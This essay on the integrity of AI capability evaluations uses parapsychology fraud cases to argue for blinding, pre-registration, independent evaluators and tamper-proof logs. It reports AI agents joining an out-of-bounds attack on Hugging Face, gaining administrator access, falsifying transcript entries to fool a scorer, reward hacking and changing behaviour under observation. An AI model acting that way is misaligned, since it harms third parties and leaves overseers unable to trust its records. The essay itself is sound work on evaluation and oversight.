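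Blind assessment does not help if the assessors record the wrong thing. In one step of the Active Site trial, participants had to choose materials from an inventory. Of the 60 people with AI who requested any, the researchers counted 56 as having chosen correctly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people had requested wrong items along with the right ones. According to the participants' laboratory notebooks, only 33 used the right items in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Poor manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than the original figures suggested.

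The models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help.

### Counting everyone in the group they were assigned to

Evaluators should analyse all participants in their assigned groups, even those who left early or broke the rules. Otherwise the groups are no longer random. For instance, if the most determined people in the control group cheat, removing them leaves a weaker group and exaggerates the gain from AI.

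The choice affected one of Active Site's results. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% of those with AI and 55.3% of those without it succeeded at one of the tasks, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. About the same number had dropped out of each group, so the second comparison may well be fair, but only the first keeps the full protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues sensibly report both and treat the first as the main result.

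If evaluators know how many people in each group used AI, they can also estimate what the gain would have been without contamination. In the earlier example, everyone in the AI group and 25% of the control group used AI, a difference of 75 percentage points. Dividing the measured gain of 7.5 points by 0.75 gives the true gain of 10 points. This works only if group assignment affects success solely through AI use. If people in the control group also gave up because they felt disadvantaged, the corrected figure will be too high.

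## Separating evaluators from the result they or their funders want

Blind grading does not help if an experimenter's hopes affect the sessions themselves. In the 1990s, two researchers with opposite hopes, Richard Wiseman and Marilyn Schlitz, tried to measure that influence. Wiseman, one of the psychologists who investigated the Princeton laboratory's walls, doubted that psi existed, while Schlitz, an American parapsychologist, thought it did. Both had studied whether people can sense a distant stare, but only Schlitz had found an effect, so they agreed to run the same experiment in the same laboratory.

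Each participant sat alone while electrodes measured their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. In another room, the experimenter stared at the participant on closed-circuit television during some periods and looked away during others, in random order. Wiseman and Schlitz used the same equipment and procedure and drew participants from the same pool, but each ran their own sessions, from greeting the participants to staring at them.

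The first round took place at Wiseman's university in Hertfordshire. Schlitz's participants reacted differently when she stared at them, while Wiseman's did not. Schlitz's result was just significant at the 5% level. A second round at her institute in California produced the same pattern.

Perhaps Schlitz put people more at ease, or had a psychic ability that Wiseman lacked. Both explanations assume that the effect is real. Otherwise, one of them may have made an unnoticed error or cheated, or the difference may have been luck. Luck is more plausible than it appears. Suppose Schlitz's result in one round is two standard errors above zero and Wiseman's is exactly zero. Both results are equally uncertain, so the gap between them is 2/√2, or about 1.4, times its own standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The combined gap from two such rounds is barely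 significant.

For their last joint study, published in 2006, the researchers separated the two jobs so that one experimenter could greet a participant and the other could do the staring. This was meant to show whether the greeting or the staring mattered. Neither experimenter found an effect. The researchers could not say whether something had disrupted a real ability or whether the earlier results had come from chance or a hidden flaw.

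AI evaluators could copy this design by having a developer's team and a sceptical outside team each run half of the same test. Agreement would be reassuring because the teams want different results. Disagreement would show that something was wrong, but finding the cause might take another experiment, as with the staring.

### A visit to Cambridge

In 1979 the psychologist Susan Blackmore went to watch ganzfeld sessions in Carl Sargent's laboratory at Cambridge. Her own experiments had found no psi, and she wanted to see why his succeeded. The laboratory chose each target by drawing a sealed envelope containing a letter that stood for one of four pictures.

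Blackmore checked the envelopes and recorded several breaches of the protocol. The worst came in a session where Sargent drew the target, which someone else should have done. An envelope for picture B was missing from the drawer at the wrong time. Sargent then came into the judging and pushed the receiver towards B, and an addition error in the ratings also favoured B. The target was B, so the session counted as a hit.

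These events could mean fraud or carelessness. Sargent did not deny what Blackmore had seen, but he called her conclusions wrong and prejudiced. His colleagues attributed the departures from protocol to random errors. When the Parapsychological Association asked Sargent for his data, he did not supply them in time, and the association let his membership lapse.

Blackmore also had something at stake, since a fault in Sargent's work would explain her own failures. Neither her suspicions nor his denial could settle the matter without the original records. Her account and the replies did not appear in print until 1987. By then, Honorton and Hyman had published their analyses of the ganzfeld studies, and nine of the 28 that Honorton pooled were Sargent's. An observer is much more useful if the laboratory cannot delay the report or withhold the data needed to check it.

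### Who wants which result

AI developers can want opposite results from very similar tests. A high score in programming or hacking helps sell a model, but on a danger test it may delay release or require expensive safeguards. A developer might even benefit from an alarming result that makes its technology look powerful.

An evaluator that needs early access has a reason to soften its criticisms, and one that developers pay has a reason to keep them willing to hire it. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI has a reason to find something worrying. Any evaluator will get more attention and influence from a striking finding than from a dull one. These interests could bias results in different directions, so readers can't correct for them by adjusting every result the same way.

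Besides paying for a test, a developer can bias its result by choosing the evaluator, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators differ in strictness, so their danger scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that hires the most lenient one will get a score about 6 points below the average of the five. Choosing the questions has a similar effect, because most models are better at some parts of a subject than others.

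A developer can leave out an awkward question if it sets the evaluation's scope, or make the question impossible to answer if it sets the schedule. If it has the right to redact, it can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. If it decides whether to publish, it can commission several evaluations and release only the most favorable, much as Meta could test 27 versions of a model in private.

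### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, which were unpublished so that models could not memorise them. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

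The details came out in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians had not known this. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

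None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But a verbal promise about training does not cover using the answers to choose between versions of a model or between settings, which a developer who has them can do without training on a single question.

Epoch AI's main safeguard was a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It is a good idea, but the set is small. If a model scores about 25% on both parts, the standard error of the difference is

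√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The gap would have to reach about 13 points, half the model's score, before it was significant. Smaller advantages would probably go unnoticed.

In April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed in between, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. But people who read only the December headline could not have known how much these choices affected the score.

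Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its work for companies, including two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026 and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. One of the OpenAI projects was an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Before accepting work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. These rules would have prevented the secrecy over FrontierMath, but they would not have kept OpenAI from having the answers.

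### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research published much more about the terms of their investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July 2026. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those are reasonable limits for a study of that attack, but they left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the further break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

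The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and the benchmark had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible. However, the agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. This left most of OpenAI's share of the blame outside the investigation.

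OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The investigators could not query the model that ran about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

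The investigators could check the larger set themselves. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any evaluator who receives evidence from an interested party can use this kind of check if there is a second record to compare it with.

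OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

OpenAI also gave feedback that led to changes in emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR says it worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. It admits this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive claims.

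Critics said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, since OpenAI could edit the report and decline to invite the investigators next time. Some wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Others replied that OpenAI had twice granted more time and data, and that the alternative was relying on the company's own account.

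The report is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes hundreds of agents joining an attack they knew was out of bounds, and it gives a different main motive for them than the company does. So the terms probably limited the questions METR could ask more than they softened what it reported. But readers can't tell which passages changed out of concern for the relationship. METR could make this easier to judge by listing each change a company requests and why METR accepted it, even where the original wording has to stay secret.

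### The missing evidence at Anthropic

METR had far more time for its next large assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR again refused payment but used free tokens.

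METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. But the report opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was holding back details that might help its competitors speed up their own work.

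Some useful evidence remained. On an index that combines benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures should be less sure of the answer than METR was, and has to take the rest of METR's confidence on trust.

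Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. The same details may also be commercially valuable or embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers might have assumed that the published figures were all the evidence.

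Private access revealed more about one of Anthropic's public claims. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, said that estimate was more likely too high than too low, and added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

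The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He also backs a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. The company would then no longer decide what to reveal, and its methods would stay hidden from competitors as long as Congress kept the material confidential.

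### Refusing the money, or pooling it

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to refuse developers' money. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it also refuses gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Evaluators that refuse this money need large donations from other sources. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which few evaluators could match.

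Evaluators that refuse payment can also depend on a company in other ways. During the OpenAI investigation, the company raised METR's rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and METR could not have read the transcripts in time without generous limits. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

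Pooled funding weakens the link between any one payer and the result. Several donors can contribute to a fund, or companies can pay a fee to a body that assigns the evaluators. The second arrangement helps only if the companies have no say in the assignment. The industry's Frontier Model Forum pooled developers' money to help pay for the Active Site trial, but its representative sat on the board that authorised publication.

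Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and they can handle secrets that private evaluators can't. But a government may want its own country's companies to succeed, and a public institute without legal powers still has to ask developers for access. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same as the private evaluator Apollo Research.

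### Standards for outside evaluation

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, produced a standard called AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. Evaluators can cite this agreed minimum when they negotiate with developers, which should shorten the negotiations. But the two sides can still disagree about how much access is enough, and because the standard is voluntary, a developer can turn away an evaluator who insists on it.

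Charnock and colleagues try to make the access requirement more specific by defining three levels. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or models with low risk |
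| AL2 | Limited access to internals, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to internals, and further training | Comprehensive | A much larger jump, or a release that depends on the result |

These levels would help readers compare evaluations, since "independent testing" can now mean three days of prompts or months inside a company. However, they measure access rather than independence. An evaluator with AL3 access could still let the developer edit the conclusions, while one with AL1 access could be completely free to publish.

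The auditing institute AVERI went further in January 2026 and proposed auditing companies' safety and security practices as a whole, not only their models. It described four levels of assurance, from a lowest level where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a highest level where their methods should withstand a company that is trying to deceive them. The highest level is far beyond current practice. After reviewing a 2025 report by Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its own methods would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

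An auditor also needs definite claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If the evidence were published, other researchers could argue about what it means, whereas with only an auditor's certificate they would have to trust a judgement that nobody yet knows how to make well. This is a strong objection to certificates, but a weaker one to narrow audits of facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported.

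### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and find nobody suitable. The second exception matters because few organisations have the skills to do these evaluations, and a developer whose terms deter evaluators could end up relying on it.

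According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They think these terms correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their interpretation, and a developer could argue that a week of prompting is appropriate. The Code is also voluntary, although a developer that does not sign it must still show in some other way that it complies with the underlying law.

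US state laws have relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

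Companies have since made broader promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. It also announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require some redactions.

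Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and this difference matters more than how many evaluators work inside the company.

### The case for insiders

The people who know an AI system best are usually those who built it, so outside evaluators who refuse all contact with them will make avoidable mistakes. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how the datasets had been put together. It also needed the company to remove a filter that was blocking its analysis of hacking transcripts. A fully independent evaluator with access only to the public model could not have investigated the incident.

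Strict rules can also shrink an already small field, because many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or have friends who do. An evaluator that serves several developers depends less on each of them, but Charnock and colleagues warn that it could inadvertently carry one company's secrets to another. Developers may respond by offering less access.

However, an evaluator can criticise a company frankly and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. Anthropic still let METR into its offices that August. One company's tolerance is weak evidence of how others would react, and a company might react differently to a finding that would stop a release.

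Redaction rights can also be much narrower than those in the Anthropic assessment. Four developers could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its first report on risks inside AI companies, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Sato listed the kinds of material that the published version left out and confirmed that none of it had affected the conclusions.

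The developer's staff can explain the system, prepare the data and point out factual errors in a draft. People whose income and future access do not depend on the developer should choose the questions, decide what counts as a pass and control publication. If secrets prevent them from publishing the evidence, a second team with no ties to the first could read the unredacted version and state whether it reaches the same conclusion. The developer should not choose the second team, and ideally one member of that team should expect the first team to be wrong.

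## Fixing the plan in advance and protecting the records

An evaluator with no financial stake may still hope for a particular answer, and anyone who handles the data alone can change it. In two of the worst scandals in parapsychology, respected experimenters altered data that they alone handled, and other people proved it using a second copy.

### Soal's score sheets

From 1941 to 1943, Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested whether Basil Shackleton could guess which of five animal pictures someone in the next room was looking at. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes the procedure. Soal prepared lists of random digits from 1 to 5, which determined the pictures. After every 50 guesses, the experimenters entered Shackleton's answers beside the target digits and counted the hits. Shackleton consistently did better than chance at guessing the next picture rather than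 the current one, so he seemed to see the future.

*From the archive* (Scott, 1988) recounts how Soal guarded against accusations of fraud. At the end of each of the 40 sessions, the team copied the score sheets by hand in front of witnesses and posted the copies to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. For years, parapsychologists cited the experiments as a model.

But the copies protected the data only after the session ended. Gretl Albert, who looked at the pictures in one session, said she had seen Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheet. His collaborator K. M. Goldney wrote a full report at the time, but Soal kept it out of print until 1960 by threatening to sue for libel. When an American psychologist asked to see an original score sheet in 1956, Soal said he had lost the records on a train.

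Critics therefore worked from Broad's copies. Scott and a colleague looked for the changes Albert had described and found that 1s were suspiciously scarce where Shackleton had guessed 4 or 5. The pattern appeared in only three sessions, including Albert's. In 1978 Betty Markwick found that Soal's supposedly random lists repeated runs of up to 25 digits. Some of the repeats contained an extra digit. *Fraud in Parapsychology and Other Sciences*, by Roe, reports that 75% of these extra digits were hits, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Soal had probably left gaps or easily altered digits in his lists, then filled in or changed them once he knew the guesses.

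He would not have needed to change much. In a later series, another receiver, Gloria Stewart, scored 25% over more than 33,000 guesses. Changing one miss in 16 to a hit is enough to raise a score from 20% to 25%.

Broad's copies did not prevent the fraud, because Soal could alter the sheets before anyone copied them. But without the copies, Markwick would have had no Shackleton data to examine.

### Levy's rats

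Walter Levy directed the parapsychology institute that J. B. Rhine had founded in North Carolina. Time's *Science* describes the experiment that ended his career in 1974. Electrodes gave rats bursts of pleasure at random moments set by radioactive decay. The rats should have received a burst half the time, but Levy reported 54%, as if the rats could foresee or influence the decay.

A computer ran the experiment, so Levy's colleagues wondered why he spent so much time near the equipment. In *Experimenter Fraud*, Kennedy describes how he and two others caught him. One of them had become suspicious during earlier research and had taped over some exposed wires, which only warned Levy that somebody had noticed. This time they secretly recorded the random signal before it reached the point where Levy could interfere with it, and one of them hid and watched him. The recording showed the 50% expected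 by chance. Levy confessed and resigned.

Kennedy argues that Levy's data alone could never have shown whether he cheated. They contained long strings of hits that were almost impossible by chance, but Levy had presented these as psi and the laboratory had accepted his explanation. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty, since an extraordinary score can be a sign of cheating or of a real advance.

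Levy insisted that his earlier work was sound. After 15 months of checks, Rhine concluded that none of the studies had completely ruled out dishonesty, and he rejected them all. According to Time, Rhine had warned in an article that March that apparatus could hide the trickery it was supposed to prevent.

Kennedy later worked in medical research, where a government auditor asked how he knew that a programmer who reformatted some data had not changed them. He answered that the laboratory had sent another copy to a second person and that a third had compared the two. He recommends making duplicates early, ideally before any experimenter learns the facts needed to bias the result, and storing them so that no single person can alter every copy. Several people could still conspire, but he thinks these steps would prevent most fraud, which usually starts when one person is alone with the data.

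### The Transparent Psi Project

The most thorough attempt to prevent such problems was the Transparent Psi Project, which repeated an experiment by Daryl Bem. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the correct curtain at random only after they had guessed. In 2011 Bem reported 53.07% correct guesses over 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, where chance predicts 50%. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project tested this claim.

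The researchers invited people who had been involved in the dispute over Bem's interpretation to help design the experiment. Of the 29 experts on the panel, 15 favoured that interpretation and 14 opposed it. The panel agreed on the plan after two rounds of review, and a journal accepted the plan before data collection began.

The plan set when the researchers could analyse the results. They would do so first after 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, then up to four more times, the last after 136,080. They could stop early only if four different statistical tests all supported the same conclusion. If the tests still did not all support the same conclusion at the end, the researchers would call the result inconclusive. Without a rule like this, researchers can keep checking and stop when chance gives them the result they want. If there is no effect and they test at the 5% level at five evenly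 spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

Every guess went to a central server, which sent the data straight to GitHub, an outside service that keeps a history of changes. The public could follow the results as they arrived. Experimenters worked from a manual and a checklist, logged each session, and had to film themselves running a scripted practice session correctly. They did not film the real sessions. Two research auditors and an IT auditor checked the project and published their findings.

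Ten laboratories tested 2,220 people, of whom 2,115 contributed to the main analysis. Participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of the 37,836 trials. All four tests supported chance performance at the first analysis, so the researchers stopped the study. The design had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%, but if the true rate were 50.2%, it would have wrongly supported chance performance more than half the time.

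Kennedy then audited the project and found several departures from the plan, which Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in a correction that August. The team had planned to track changes to the experiment's software on GitLab, another outside service, as they happened, but a new developer misunderstood and kept the history only on the project's own server. That server's login records were overwritten every few days. The team could not afford an independent IT auditor, so it used one who worked at a participating university and had published with the researcher leading that university's part of the project. The team also added two test accounts to the list of exclusions ten days after data collection began.

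These lapses are very unlikely to have produced a result so close to chance. But if participants had scored 53%, sceptics would have had good reason to ask about the missing login records. Evaluators can't know the result in advance, so they need records good enough to defend even the result people least want to believe.

### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman declined to join the project and published his emails with Kekecs about the decision in *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*.

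He argued that registering a plan cannot make up for tiny effects and poor measurements. A huge sample might reveal an effect of 0.003 on some scale, but the effect might be −0.002 in the next group of people and 0.001 in the one after that. Small leaks in the experiment could produce differences of the same size, so a statistically significant result would mean little.

Kekecs replied that the task was as simple as guessing coin flips, so it was hard to see what could produce false success once the researchers had ruled out biased practices. He also said the main aim was to find out whether a divided field could agree on what counts as credible evidence.

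Later experiments gave Gelman's objection some support. Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* reports that an online version produced 49.48% correct guesses, slightly below chance. The researchers registered a prediction that the next result would also be below chance, and it was, at 49.65% over 127,000 trials. A deviation that large would occur by chance only about once in 77 attempts. A third study with 217,800 trials then got 50.07%, which is consistent with chance. Registration stopped the researchers from inventing their prediction afterwards, but it could not show what had caused the second result.

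Registering a plan makes it harder for evaluators to change their analysis after seeing the results, but it doesn't improve the test itself. If half the questions have leaked, the score will be wrong even if evaluators follow the plan perfectly. They should therefore check the questions and the scorer before registering the plan.

### What to fix before testing a model

A plan for a dangerous capability evaluation needs to settle the choices that could change the verdict.

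| Choice | What to write down | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and active safeguards | Evaluators test a more cautious version than the one customers get |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, memory and software versions | A weak setup hides an ability |
| Budget | Tokens, time and money for each attempt | Evaluators stop when they like the score |
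| Attempts | Number per task and the rule for combining them | A rare success looks like a reliable skill, or disappears |
| Exclusions | Treatment of crashes, refusals and cheating | Evaluators drop inconvenient runs |
| Threshold | Scores that would establish or rule out the danger, and the range between them | Evaluators move the threshold to fit the score |
| Consequence | Who must act, how and by when | The model crosses the threshold and nothing changes |

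The number of attempts alone can decide the result. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 100. All these figures can be useful, but a developer that chooses which one to report after seeing the results can make the same model look safe or dangerous.

Decisions about which runs to exclude can also change the result. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and refuses in 30. Its success rate is 20% if refusals count as failures and 29% if evaluators leave them out. With a threshold of 25%, that choice determines whether the model crosses it. Leaving refusals out usually gives a better estimate of what the model could do without safeguards, but it would be better still to rerun those tasks on a version that does not refuse.

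Publishing the whole plan could help a developer prepare for the test or a future model recognise it. Evaluators can instead give a dated copy to an outside body, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file. A fingerprint alone doesn't stop an evaluator from registering ten plans and revealing only the most convenient one, so the outside body should keep a public record of how many plans each evaluator has registered and what became of them.

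### Changing the plan midway

A complete ban on changes to the plan would make dangerous capability evaluations worse, because evaluators often discover better elicitation methods during testing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important details available. An evaluator who discovers an improvement like this halfway through and ignores it will report a score they know to be too low.

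An evaluator who finds a better method partway through should finish the planned runs if possible, then report the improved result separately and say when and why the method changed. A harness tuned on particular tasks may do unusually well on them, so the evaluator should confirm the improvement on other tasks. Comparisons with older models also require rerunning those models, as METR did when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget.

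Evaluators may also need to repair a broken task or scorer. A repair is easiest to defend if the person who decides on it doesn't know which models it will help and the evaluator applies it to every model. The Active Site researchers met the first condition when they lowered a pass mark before learning which participants had used AI.

Changes that bring a model back under a threshold deserve the most suspicion, but they can still be right, as when METR disallowed successes that GPT-5.4 achieved by reward hacking. Evaluators should publish the results with and without the change and let an outsider see the disqualified runs. If they come to think the threshold itself was wrong, they should still apply it to the current model and change it for the next one.

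### Logs the agent cannot reach

All of this depends on an accurate record of what happened. For an AI agent, the main record is the transcript, which some agents tried to falsify during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

METR found falsified entries, in which the recorded command or response was not what had happened, in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. The real share was probably somewhat higher, because METR's automated search missed several known cases and METR could not rule out subtler falsification. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but false entries mislead investigators too.

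The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

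Levy's colleagues solved the same problem by recording the signal before he could touch it. In an AI evaluation, a separate machine that the agent can't access should record each command and response as it happens, with the time. The log should accept new entries but not changes or deletions. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the one before, which makes changes to old entries detectable. But a protected log is no better than Soal's witnessed copies if its entries were false when recorded, so the recording has to take place outside any system the agent could control.

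Evaluators can then compare this log with the transcript and with records from the computers the agent used. Any command that is missing from one of them needs an explanation. Kennedy's rule also applies to the staff, so at least one copy should be with someone who has no stake in the result and cannot alter the other copies.

Recording from outside the agent's environment also makes the agent less likely to notice the monitor. This matters because AI models change their behaviour when they notice one. The parapsychologist Dean Radin made a similar complaint about the Transparent Psi Project, saying that its strict monitoring could disturb the effect it was meant to measure, though in psi research that argument can conveniently excuse any failure.

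### What the reporting standards ask for

Two documents set out what evaluators should report. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge and drew on advice from 23 experts. It addresses the quality of the report, not of the test. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers outside evaluations of capabilities and safeguards more generally.

| Subject | STREAM's summary checklist | OpenAI's playbook |
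|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions or answers | No specific item | Checks for contamination, and their effect on the score |
| Recognising the test and sandbagging | No specific item | Checks for both |
| Reward hacking | No specific item | Review of samples in every assessment |
| Grading | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed | Scoring method |
| Blinding of graders | No specific item | No specific item |
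| Plan fixed in advance | Results that would overturn the conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered them | Harnesses for comparisons chosen beforehand, but no registration |
| Protection of logs | No specific item | No specific item |

STREAM explains how a result leads to a decision better than OpenAI's playbook does. A report that follows STREAM should also state how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. The playbook is stronger on leaks, perhaps because it covers agents that can search and cheat. A developer could follow both and still let graders see the model's name, or rely on a log the agent could edit.

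NIST's work on guidance has addressed automated benchmark evaluations, and the international network of AI safety institutes is trying to make its members' tests comparable. Both could close these gaps by requiring evaluators to state what each grader knew and who could have altered each record.

### Publishing without giving away the questions

Outsiders need details to check an evaluation, but publishing the questions can ruin the test for the next model, and some answers could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The report would then include a statement from that body.

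The Transparent Psi Project did something similar with its training videos, which it kept private to protect the experimenters. The auditors watched the videos and published an assessment. Under this arrangement, readers have to trust somebody whose independence they may be unable to judge, as the trouble with the project's IT auditor shows. The outside body should therefore disclose its ties to the developer and list what it checked and anything it asked for but did not get.

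Evaluators can publish much of their data even when they keep the questions private. They can give each question a code and publish the result of every attempt under that code, along with the budget used and any exclusions. Readers can then recalculate the score, see whether it depends on a few questions, and compare models question by question. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file in advance lets evaluators prove later that nobody replaced the difficult questions. When evaluators retire the questions, they can release them with the transcripts, after removing anything still dangerous.

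Kekecs and colleagues published their results as they came in, but they warn against doing this when staff need to remain unaware of the outcome. A grader who could see a running total would know how close the model was to the threshold. Evaluators can still send each result to an outside store immediately, as Kekecs and colleagues did, but keep the store closed until grading is finished.

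## Testing the protocol and searching the results for leaks

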